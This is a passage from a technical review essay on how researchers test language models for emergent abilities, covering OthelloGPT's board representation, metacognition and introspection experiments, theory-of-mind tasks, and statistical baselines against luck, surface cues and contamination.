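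Measures of change inside a network appeal to anyone who wants warning of a dangerous ability, but almost all the evidence for them is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues stress. Researchers built the measure for grokking, for example, from the finished mechanism and then applied it to earlier stages of training. Howe's forecasts of induction are an exception because they were made in advance. Grokking experiments also differ from ordinary pre-training in the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it.

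### OthelloGPT: a board or a bag of heuristics?

Induction and clock arithmetic have simple mechanisms that people can recognise. OthelloGPT is a harder case, because researchers describe it in different ways even though they agree on much of what is inside it.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 25 million parameters on lists of legal moves, without giving it the rules or a board. Over 99% of its predicted moves were legal. Memorised games can't explain this, because the network also predicted legal moves in a quarter of the game tree that the experimenters had withheld from training (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025).

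Researchers looked for a board inside the network using probes, which are small separate models trained to predict some fact, here the contents of a square, from the network's internal activity. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) summarise the early results in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activities, got the colour of squares wrong more than 20% of the time, while more flexible probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. But van Duijn and colleagues caution that a flexible probe may work out the board itself from the list of moves. This became less of a concern when researchers labelled discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white, because linear probes then reached more than 99% accuracy.

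Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, worked out how impressed to be by such figures. His floor is the accuracy available from a simple description of the input, in this case who placed each disc, ignoring every later change of colour. His ceiling is a perfect score, since the moves determine the board. The share of the gap that a probe closes is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

When discs are labelled "black" and "white", the floor is 0.80 and the linear probe scores 0.74, so U is −0.30. That probe gives no evidence that the network keeps track of discs changing colour. When they are labelled "mine" and "theirs", the floor is 0.81 and the probe scores 0.99, so U is 0.92 (calculated from unrounded figures). The network therefore holds most of the information that a simple record of moves can't supply, in a form that a linear probe can read.

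The editing experiments matter more because information can sit in a network without affecting anything. Researchers changed the internal activity so that the probe detected a different disc on one square, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the *edited* board. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) notes that this worked even for positions that no real game could reach, and concludes that the network acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. The paper accepts calling this "understanding" within Othello, but does not think it justifies wider claims.

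The case for heuristics starts from how the network works out the state of the board. Singh and colleagues describe one neuron that appears to follow this rule: if a disc was just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule often works, but it fails when the move on A4 trapped discs along another line and left B4 unchanged. The neuron covers only one spot on the board, whereas a programmer would write one general rule for all 64 squares.

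Many other neurons are like it. Singh and colleagues could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. They then switched off the neurons that seemed to detect one pattern that makes a move legal. With the central squares excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what their descriptions predict, but the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of positions, so other parts of the network must contribute.

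The two descriptions are more compatible than they sound, because one concerns what the network represents and the other concerns how it computes and uses that representation. A large collection of local rules can produce a usable representation of the board, which the network can then use to pick a move. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) treats such cases as evidence for a world model that explains only part of the system's behaviour, and that reading seems right here.

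The size of that part depends on the training. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves is low but grows during the game, to about 7% near the end. They also cite Vafa and colleagues, who studied a version trained on championship games instead of random ones. It could give different predictions for the same board reached by different openings, and when the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. A network can behave like this and still look nearly perfect on the usual tests, which check whether its next moves are legal and whether the board can be read from inside the network.

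Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, varied the rules of the game instead. They trained the same architecture on ordinary Othello and on three simplified versions. Probes could read the board well in every case, but each simplification made the board harder to edit. In one version, discs never change colour, and a disc's colour depends only on its square. A network trained on that game does not need to track colours separately, so it is not surprising that changing a colour inside it does little. Editing also worked much less well in a version where discs change colour less often, 0.27 per move instead of 2.2. This result is more telling because the legal moves in that version still depend on the whole board.

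These results suggest that training gives a network a usable representation of the board when prediction requires one, and a looser representation otherwise. However, a failed edit is only weak evidence that a usable representation is missing, since the experimenters may have edited the wrong part of the network. The main comparison also used one seed per game, although results varied little across three seeds in shorter runs.

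Whether OthelloGPT's board counts as emergent again depends on the comparison. Nobody programmed it, and it is a compact summary that predicts legal moves, so it fits Krakauer and colleagues' minimum requirement better than the collection of local rules does. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. But there is no sign that this ability appears suddenly as networks get larger. Singh and colleagues cite work that found a linear representation of the board even in a network with one layer and one attention head, and that this representation grew stronger with depth.

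### Looking inside for self-checking

Internal evidence is most useful where the test score is uninformative or ambiguous. During grokking, test accuracy stayed flat while the general method developed, and counting correct answers would not have shown that the Pythia models mainly lacked information about where to look. In other cases, a better behavioural test was enough. New sentences revealed which grammar rule a model had learned, and substituted moves revealed flaws in the championship version of OthelloGPT. Researchers can often check the same suspicion either by examining the network or by giving it a harder test.

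Neither patching nor probing can show where an ability came from. Even if someone found the attention heads responsible for "wait" in OLMo-3, the word would still have come from the reasoning in the model's training data. Finding a mechanism also doesn't settle what to call it. A pattern of activity that appears whenever a solution contains an arithmetic error might be part of a general capacity for self-monitoring, or it might only detect that two numbers don't match. Distinguishing between these would require testing other kinds of errors, including the model's own.

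The methods suggest an experiment to test the claim that reinforcement learning improves self-checking. Researchers could give OLMo-3's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning the same correct and faulty solutions, patch attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, and measure d′ and c. They would need to choose which heads to patch using one set of problems, test them on another, and compare the results with those from randomly chosen heads. If d′ rose, the earlier model could already use signs of an error but had lacked a reliable way to find them. If only c fell, patching would have made the model more likely to write "wait" but no better at telling when it should.

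## Higher-order cognitive functions and how to test for them

Deciding whether a mechanism inside OLMo-3 counts as self-monitoring requires a definition of self-monitoring and tests for it. Psychologists have worked on both for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their definitions and tests.

### Functions and the tasks people solve with them

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from psychology and neuroscience to apply to AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Planning is working out a sequence of future actions to achieve a goal. Inhibition is suppressing a habitual response in favour of one that suits the goal. Cognitive flexibility, or switching, is moving between tasks or ways of thinking. Metacognition includes knowing one's own abilities and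 limits, monitoring (such as noticing an error) and control (changing course as a result). Theory of mind includes understanding what others intend and feel.

*Metacognition in LLMs*, a literature survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), treats introspection as a part of metacognition. It defines introspection as acquiring knowledge that originates in one's internal states and that outside observers can't access.

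An AI system may solve a task without using the higher-order function that people use to solve it. The Tower of Hanoi, for example, is a common test of planning. The player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. People usually have to think several moves ahead, but a program can solve the puzzle without looking ahead by repeating two steps. It moves the smallest disc one peg to the right (or from the last peg back to the first), then makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disc. Scrambled starting positions expose such a program, because with five discs it loops forever without solving the puzzle from 195 of the 243 legal positions.

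Tests of inhibition have a different weakness, which is that a system can pass them without inhibiting anything. In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red", and they slow down when the ink is blue because they have to suppress the habit of reading. A colour sensor would get every answer right, but it has no habit to suppress. Before using such a test on an AI system, researchers have to show that the system has the habit, for instance by finding more errors when word and colour conflict than when they match. Tests of switching have a similar problem, because a model that receives each question in a new conversation has no earlier task to switch from.

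A test has construct validity if it measures the capacity it is named after. Burnell and colleagues say tests commonly lack it because the tasks don't isolate the function or because the material was already in the system's training data. In *Machine Psychometrics*, a position paper from the company Evolutionairy AI, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) add that a model can learn to write "I may be wrong" and remain badly calibrated, so a test that rewards humble language would measure style. Psychologists check construct validity by comparing scores. Two planning tests should agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a reading test. If a model's results don't show that pattern, at least one of the planning tests probably measures something else.

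### Ten faculties and a comparison with people

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning, inhibition and switching. The other two, problem solving and social cognition (which includes theory of mind), combine several of the basic ones.

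One proposal is to test AI systems in three stages. Testers would first run a system on a wide range of tasks, kept private so that it could not have trained on them. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each cognitive faculty. The resulting profile could show a system above the median in nine faculties and far below it in the tenth, which an average would hide.

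So far this is only a proposal. The profiles in the paper are of invented systems, and Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Tools also complicate the comparison. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, but if a system searches the web during a test of historical memory, the test only measures whether it can search.

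A percentile measures how well a system performs, regardless of the mechanism it uses. Burnell and colleagues intend this, and say that they are neutral about mechanisms. Yet they also write that automatic pattern matching would not usually count as reasoning, and that planning broadly means building and pruning a tree of decisions. Both are claims about mechanisms. They could reply that the mechanism stops mattering once the tasks are varied enough, because a shortcut that works on every variation is as good as actual reasoning or planning. This is fair when deciding whether to use a system, but less helpful for determining whether planning has emerged, since no test contains every variation.

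### Working out abilities from patterns of failure

Most tasks require several abilities at once, so a single failure is hard to interpret. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, combine results from many tasks whose demands they know. Their "measurement layout" is a diagram of which abilities affect which results, with a formula for every link. In a simplified version, the chance of success is

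P(success) = σ(a₁ − t₁) × σ(a₂ − t₂) × …, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here aᵢ is the system's level of ability i, and tᵢ is the level the task demands. The terms multiply because good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see. Full layouts also include noise and biases, such as a preference for turning left. Software then infers the ability levels that best explain the results.

An agent that has to fetch a reward from behind a wall needs navigation, memory and object permanence (the understanding that hidden things still exist). If its navigation and memory each exceed the task's demands by 2, and its object permanence falls short by 2, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, or about 9%. Without the wall, the task no longer requires object permanence, and the chance rises to 78%. An agent that fails only when the reward is out of sight probably lacks object permanence.

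To test the method, one team invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results, and a second team tried to infer the abilities without seeing them. The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly. It missed the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with rules such as going to where the reward was last visible. Detecting a fraudster that used this rule would require tasks in which the reward moves while out of sight. The team also misjudged an agent that could handle hidden objects only in tasks with cups, because the layout did not include task type. A layout can therefore distinguish only between explanations that its designers thought of.

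The method did better with 68 real agents from a competition. For those that succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time, it predicted results on new tasks more accurately than their average scores did.

Burnell and colleagues suggest using a related technique, item response theory, to score systems on the cognitive faculties they identify. It uses many systems' answers to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each system together. Burden and colleagues had avoided it because the estimates can change whenever a new system is added to the comparison, which happens constantly in AI. A measurement layout needs results from only one system, but researchers have to know in advance which demands matter.

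### Metacognition: does confidence track accuracy?

Most tests of metacognition in language models compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. But a model that is better at a task also tends to have more informative confidence, even if it is no better at judging its own answers. Signal detection theory, the source of the d′ that Kou and colleagues calculated for "wait", offers a way to separate task ability from self-judgment.

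Suppose a model sorts 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, and labels 84.1% of the positive ones (the hit rate) and 15.9% of the negative ones (the false-alarm rate) as positive. Its skill at this task is

d′ = z(0.841) − z(0.159) = 1 − (−1) = 2.

The theory assumes that each sentence produces a single number x, the strength of the evidence that the sentence is positive. On average x is 1 for positive sentences and −1 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the model answers "positive" whenever x is above 0.

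Suppose the model also rates its confidence as high or low. An ideal observer would give a high rating when x is far from 0. If it set its cut-off so that 59% of its correct answers received a high rating, only 14% of its wrong answers would. If the model instead gives high ratings to 59% of its correct answers and 36% of its wrong ones, its ratings match those of an ideal observer whose d′ on the task is only 1.

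This value is called meta-d′: the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings actually seen. The usual summary is

M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′,

which here is 1/2. The model has used its evidence for its confidence ratings only as well as an ideal observer with half its sensitivity. A weaker model with a d′ of 1 and identical ratings would have an M-ratio of 1, because it would be making the best possible use of what it had. Comparing only the 59% and the 36% would make the two models look equally good at judging themselves.

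Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models classified sentences in three tasks: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each task had at least 10,000 trials, and the models rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings carried information about errors, but less than an ideal observer's would have. Correcting for skill could reverse a comparison. For example, DeepSeek's confidence ratings on the first task were better than Mistral's on the second by a common measure that ignores d′, but worse by M-ratio.

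They also tested metacognitive control by warning the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk. In most cases the models became less likely to give that answer. Avoiding it regardless of the evidence would have lowered d′. In the example above, changing 30% of the "positive" labels to "negative" at random would lower d′ from 2 to about 1.4. But d′ showed no clear change in 23 of 27 comparisons, which suggests that the models mostly changed their answers where the evidence was weak. GPT-5 accounted for three of the four exceptions.

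Meta-d′ works only when there are two possible answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, explains what happens when researchers apply it to open-ended questions by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two options. Both d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of results, so the M-ratio comes out near 1 whatever the model does. Cacioli instead uses the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence ratings remove:

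I(correct; confidence) / H(correct),

where H is the uncertainty in bits and I is the part of it that confidence resolves. In the labelling example, this is about 3% for the model and 13% for the ideal observer. Since even the ideal observer is so far from 100%, the measure can't show on its own how much room a model has to improve.

For four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the share was between 15% and 30% on a set of trivia questions. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Cacioli then found that the automatic grader often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences and had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. After the correction, the relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another. Grading mistakes can distort any test of this kind, because marking a correct answer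 wrong makes a justified high rating look like overconfidence.

The wider evidence is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that models are often overconfident and, unlike people, struggle to adjust their confidence after seeing how they did. Leading models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but their predictions don't improve as they become familiar with it. Long reasoning can raise accuracy while making confidence less informative. A few studies found that models judged their own accuracy better than people did, though these studies often used fewer than 50 examples.

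None of these measures requires a second process that monitors the first. In the theory behind meta-d′, the ideal observer bases its confidence on x, the same evidence that decided its answer. A system that only reads off the strength of its evidence would therefore be expected to have an M-ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 would mean that confidence used additional information, but Servajean and Servajean point out that this can happen when more evidence arrives between the answer and the rating.

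An even simpler process uses only the question. Obscure topics are hard for most models, so a model that lowered its confidence whenever a topic was obscure would seem to know its own limits. A suitable control is a second model that has learned from the first model's past successes and failures but has no access to its internal activity. If the second model predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model's confidence ratings do, those ratings are not evidence of self-knowledge.

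### Introspection: can a model report its own state?

In one type of introspection test, researchers run sentences through a model, measure some feature of its internal activity, and sort the sentences into two groups by the result. They show the model labelled examples from each group and have it label new sentences. Models score well above chance. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that a simple classifier could match them using only the input, before any of the network's layers had processed it. When the researchers used a feature unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than they would have by always choosing the more common label. The models had probably been classifying the sentences rather than detecting their own internal activity.

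A better test changes the internal activity and leaves the text alone. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes experiments of this kind, which Anthropic first published in 2025. The method, concept injection, works as follows:

1. Record the model's activity at one layer on the prompt "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activity on the same prompt with other words. The difference is a vector for the concept of bread.
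2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. On injection trials, add the vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activity at that layer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model coherently reports an injected thought, names the right concept, and reports the thought before mentioning the concept.

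The last condition stops the model from succeeding by reading its own output and noticing that it keeps talking about bread. Asking *whether* there is an injected thought also matters, because an injected "bread" vector will push a model towards the word "bread" whether or not the model detects the injection. There is no obvious reason why the vector would push it towards "yes".

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials, and it reported no injected thoughts in any of 100 control trials. Lindsey stresses that the model usually failed. Random vectors worked less well than concept vectors, succeeding on only 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength.

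The simplest alternative explanation is that injection makes a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used stricter controls on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In one control, they asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought, and at many layers Qwen said "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials. But it reported injected thoughts even more often at such settings, so a readiness to say "yes" explains only part of the result.

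The models were much worse at naming the injected concept than at detecting an injection. At the best layers, Qwen detected an injection in 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 32%, but neither named the right concept in more than 14%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is.

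Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel accept that concept injection gives a model something to report that isn't in the text. But they argue that "someone altered my activity" and "my activity is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so the experiment can't distinguish them. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody altered its activity directly. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections, even after instructions to tell the two apart. This is consistent with a general mechanism for detecting unusual states, which could be as simple as a rule that reports tampering whenever total activity exceeds a threshold.

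Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, changed the task so that a model biased towards saying "yes" would be less likely to pass. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions in a fixed text, or at none, and the model had to name the position or answer "none". Three small models named the right position in 44 to 66% of injection trials, against 10% for random guesses among the positions. These figures are inflated because the researchers had kept only the concepts that worked best in preliminary trials. One of the models was wrong on 37% of the trials without an injection.

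They then found two groups of attention heads. One group, in the middle layers, affected whether the model reported an injection. The other, one or two heads in a later layer, helped select the position it reported. When the researchers redirected the second group's attention, the model's answer usually moved to the new position. A bias towards "yes" can't explain this, but a mechanism that detects an anomaly and tracks its position could. Zou and colleagues don't see that as an objection, because their definition of introspection can include detecting an internal change. So they disagree with Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel partly about what counts as introspection.

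Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness has four conditions. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, it must depend causally on that state, this influence must be internal instead of passing through the model's earlier output, and the model must represent the state *as* its own before reporting it. The experiments provide good evidence for the first three conditions in some trials. Lindsey says they don't directly demonstrate the fourth, which a general alarm that only detects something unusual would not meet.

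The random vectors pose another unresolved problem. Experimenters usually match them to the concept vectors in size, but *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that two vectors of the same size can disrupt a model's processing to different degrees. A model that detected the disruption would appear to have detected the concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested checkpoints of OLMo-3.1 from each stage of training to find when the ability to detect injections appears. After pre-training and fine-tuning, the model made many false reports and couldn't tell injections from controls. It first told them apart after training on pairs of better and worse responses. No subject area in those pairs was essential, so the ability is plausibly emergent in the sense that nobody trained the model for it.

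The same paper argues that models can detect more than they report. When the researchers removed a direction involved in refusing requests from the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. These rates give a d′ of about 1.8. The original model's d′ was already about 1.9 if its true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, which would usually show up as zero in a few hundred trials. Removing the direction may therefore have made the model readier to report injections without making it better at detecting them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports the idea of hidden detection with another model, whose token probabilities reflected injections that its written answers denied.

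### Theory of mind: false beliefs and false photographs

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches someone put an object in one place and leave. Someone else then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. To answer correctly, the child must set aside what they know and use what the absent person believes.

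At least two simple rules can produce correct answers without the ability being tested: repeating the answer to a familiar story, and naming the first place mentioned. The second rule would score 100% on a set of stories in which the character never sees the object being moved. If the character sees the move in half the stories, the rule scores only 50%. Scoring the stories in matched pairs, with credit only for getting both right, would reduce its score to zero.

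*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes how early tests handled the first rule. For a study by Kosinski, an assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new stories, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. But new stories can still follow a familiar plot, a weakness Rogers and Luccioni saw in "new" test questions generally.

In 2023, Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on altered versions of well-known stories about false beliefs. In one original story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that they would expect chocolate. It passed many of the original stories but failed the altered versions, which suggests that it relied on the familiar plot rather than on what the character knew.

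One reply is that a language model learns about the world from text and has never seen a transparent bag, so it might understand beliefs and still fail because it doesn't understand transparency. Researchers could check this by also asking the model whether the person can see the popcorn. If it answers "yes" but still predicts that the person will be wrong about what's in the bag, it has a problem with beliefs, whereas a "no" shows only that it doesn't understand transparent bags. Either way, the failures came from a model from the early 2020s and are poor evidence about models of late 2026.

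By then the question had changed from whether language models can pass false-belief tasks to how they do it. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) studied the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B and ran some further analyses on Gemma 2. They compared matched sets of prompts, including stories about false photographs. If an object moves after being photographed, the photograph becomes outdated just as an absent person's belief would, but the task doesn't require reasoning about a mind. They also used tasks without natural language, based on aliasing. In programming, an alias is a second name for the same stored value, so it reflects any change to that value, whereas a copy may not.

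Sahin and colleagues found attention heads in the middle layers that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world, and a separate group in later layers that retrieves the answer. They conclude that general machinery for detecting such differences contributes substantially to success on false-belief tasks, though there may also be machinery specific to beliefs. This makes plain memorisation an unlikely explanation for these models' success, but it also makes a high score on the classic task weak evidence of an ability specific to reasoning about minds.

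A person can also update a belief about the move after hearing of it by telephone or working it out from footprints, while a photograph stays the same. Stories that mix seeing, hearing and inferring would therefore test more of what people mean by theory of mind, and a model that treated beliefs exactly like photographs would fail them.

### Would people pass?

On the deflationary reading, models pass these tests through simpler processes: they track the strength of evidence instead of monitoring themselves, detect a general anomaly instead of introspecting, and detect mismatches instead of using theory of mind. The usual reply is that we don't hold people to a higher standard. We accept a friend's account of her own thoughts without checking how she arrived at it, and human theory of mind may also rely partly on general-purpose processes.

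The reply is right about everyday life but not about the laboratory. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel took many of their controls from research on people, which they describe as full of negative results. Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people often invent explanations for their own behaviour. Later work found that people who seem to be inspecting their memories may be relying on shallow cues such as familiarity. By these standards, human introspection is also patchy. Lederman and Mahowald think Nisbett and Wilson's account closely resembles their own models, which detect that something is unusual and make up the rest.

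It is still reasonable to judge language models more strictly than people when the evidence is a verbal report. Models' training data are full of people describing their inner lives, so, as Lindsey notes, a model can learn to talk like someone who introspects whether or not it does. This doesn't justify a stricter standard for the mechanism behind an ability. If relying on general-purpose mechanisms rules out theory of mind in a model, it should also rule it out in people who rely on the same kind of mechanisms.

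Researchers had a similar dispute about animals, some of which behave as though they know when they are uncertain. Critics explained this behaviour without assuming any self-monitoring. According to Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, the debate advanced only when researchers combined behavioural tests with brain recordings. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* points out that language models allow a more direct experiment than the methods used on people, because a researcher can change a model's internal state and know exactly what the change was.

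## Baselines and the explanations they rule out

Most claims that an AI system has developed a new ability rest on test scores, and beating a baseline rules out only one other explanation for a score. A model that scores above chance may still be relying on a crude cue, and one that also outscores a baseline using only that cue may have memorised the answers.

| Rival explanation | Baseline | What remains open if the model beats it |
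|---|---|---|
| Luck | The score from guessing, or from always giving the commonest answer | Whether the model uses a crude method |
| Surface cues | A simple rule, or a small model that sees only the cues | Whether it uses cues that nobody has thought of |
| Memory | New questions, or altered versions of old ones | Whether it has practised on very similar questions |
| Architecture alone | The same network with random weights | Which stage of training produced the ability |
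| An ability already present | An earlier checkpoint, the base model, or a fine-tuned smaller model | Whether the baseline had enough help to show the ability |
| Help from the prompt | The same questions without solved examples | Whether earlier training supplied the same help |

### Luck

Take a test of 100 questions with four options each. A model that guesses gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 4.3. Its chance of getting at least 34 right is

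P(X ≥ 34) = Σ C(100, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.03,

where the sum runs from k = 34 to 100 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 100. A score of 34 on a single test is therefore reasonable evidence that the model did more than guess. But if a model guesses its way through 50 such tests, one or two scores of 34 or more are to be expected, and the chance of at least one is about 75%. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same problem about BIG-Bench.

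The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests the threshold becomes 0.1%, and a model needs 40 right answers to pass. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method ranks the m results from least to most probable under guessing, finds the last one whose probability is at most 5% × rank/m, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that this method limits the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted results, while Bonferroni limits the chance of making any false discovery.

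The number of comparisons between models also grows quickly, because K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and found at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. He then compared six real models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards.

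All these calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage are not. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the correct standard error was 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored such grouping. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test that can expose errors of this kind. Researchers compare two sets of answers from the same model, and if the analysis keeps finding differences between them, the analysis is faulty.

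Random guessing is sometimes the wrong baseline for ruling out luck. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had language models look for 19 kinds of writing flaw in exam questions. Flaws were so rare in one set that always answering "no flaw" would have been right 93% of the time. GPT-5 was right 87% of the time, which is better than a coin toss but worse than the constant answer. But GPT-5 found some of the flaws, which the constant answer never could, so accuracy was a poor metric for this task.

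### Surface cues

Language models can answer some multiple-choice questions without seeing the question. In an example from Balepur and colleagues, the options are polystyrene plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is about recycling. The first method is a shortcut, while the second uses some of the knowledge that the test is meant to measure. To separate them, Balepur and colleagues asked models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. They counted an answer as a shortcut only when it was right and the guessed question was wrong.

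The same problem arises for self-monitoring, where the control is a predictor with no access to the model's internal activity. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) built one from sBERT, a text-processing network with 22.7 million parameters, and trained it to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer a question correctly. They measured AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 50%. The small predictor scored between 67% and 83% on six sets of questions. On the set where it scored 83%, a predictor that read LLaMA's internal activity scored 89%, so most of that predictor's advantage over guessing could be achieved without access to LLaMA's internal activity.

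Seo and colleagues also tested both predictors on subjects that had not appeared in their training questions. The small predictor fell from 83% to 58% and the internal one from 89% to 70%, so the gap between them grew from 6 to 13 points. This suggests that LLaMA's activity contains some information about what LLaMA knows. But part of the gap may arise because LLaMA probably represents the question better than the small network does.

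A second model of similar strength is a fairer control. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This comparison is of limited use because Llama answered 78.3% of the benchmark's questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. When both models were also given Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge.

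Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could solve problems from six benchmarks. If the models knew their own strengths, a model that said "yes" to a problem should usually have done better on it than one that said "no". The observed link was barely stronger than when the models' answers were shuffled, and it vanished after a control for differences in overall accuracy. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which items were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said "yes".

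Mathematics seemed to be an exception only because some reasoning models started solving the problem when asked about their confidence. Moran and Whiting exclude such attempts by definition because they want to measure self-assessment without an attempt at the task. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a person who tests their ability by starting a sum also learns something about themselves.

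*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It found that confidence still tracked correctness after adjusting for case difficulty, so difficulty as measured there can't fully explain the result. But a model could still pass this test by relying on signs of difficulty that other models also detect. Comparing its confidence with theirs on the same cases would be a stricter test.

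### Memory

Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In test-data contamination, the model has seen the test questions or near copies of them, and may remember the answers. In task contamination, the model has seen the benchmark's practice questions. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may need to reason about the fourth, but after 10,000 of them it may only need to complete a familiar pattern.

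Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers look for indirect signs that a model has seen the test questions. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for questions from 12 benchmarks and found 47% of those in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The true share may be higher, because their tool missed many questions that human searchers found. Models also tended to score higher on questions that were online. Memorisation could explain this, but those questions might also be easier.

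Another way to test for memorization is to reword the questions. When *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from the MMLU exam, the accuracy of six models fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and in ethics. Rewording can also make a question harder to understand, so memorization may not explain the whole drop.

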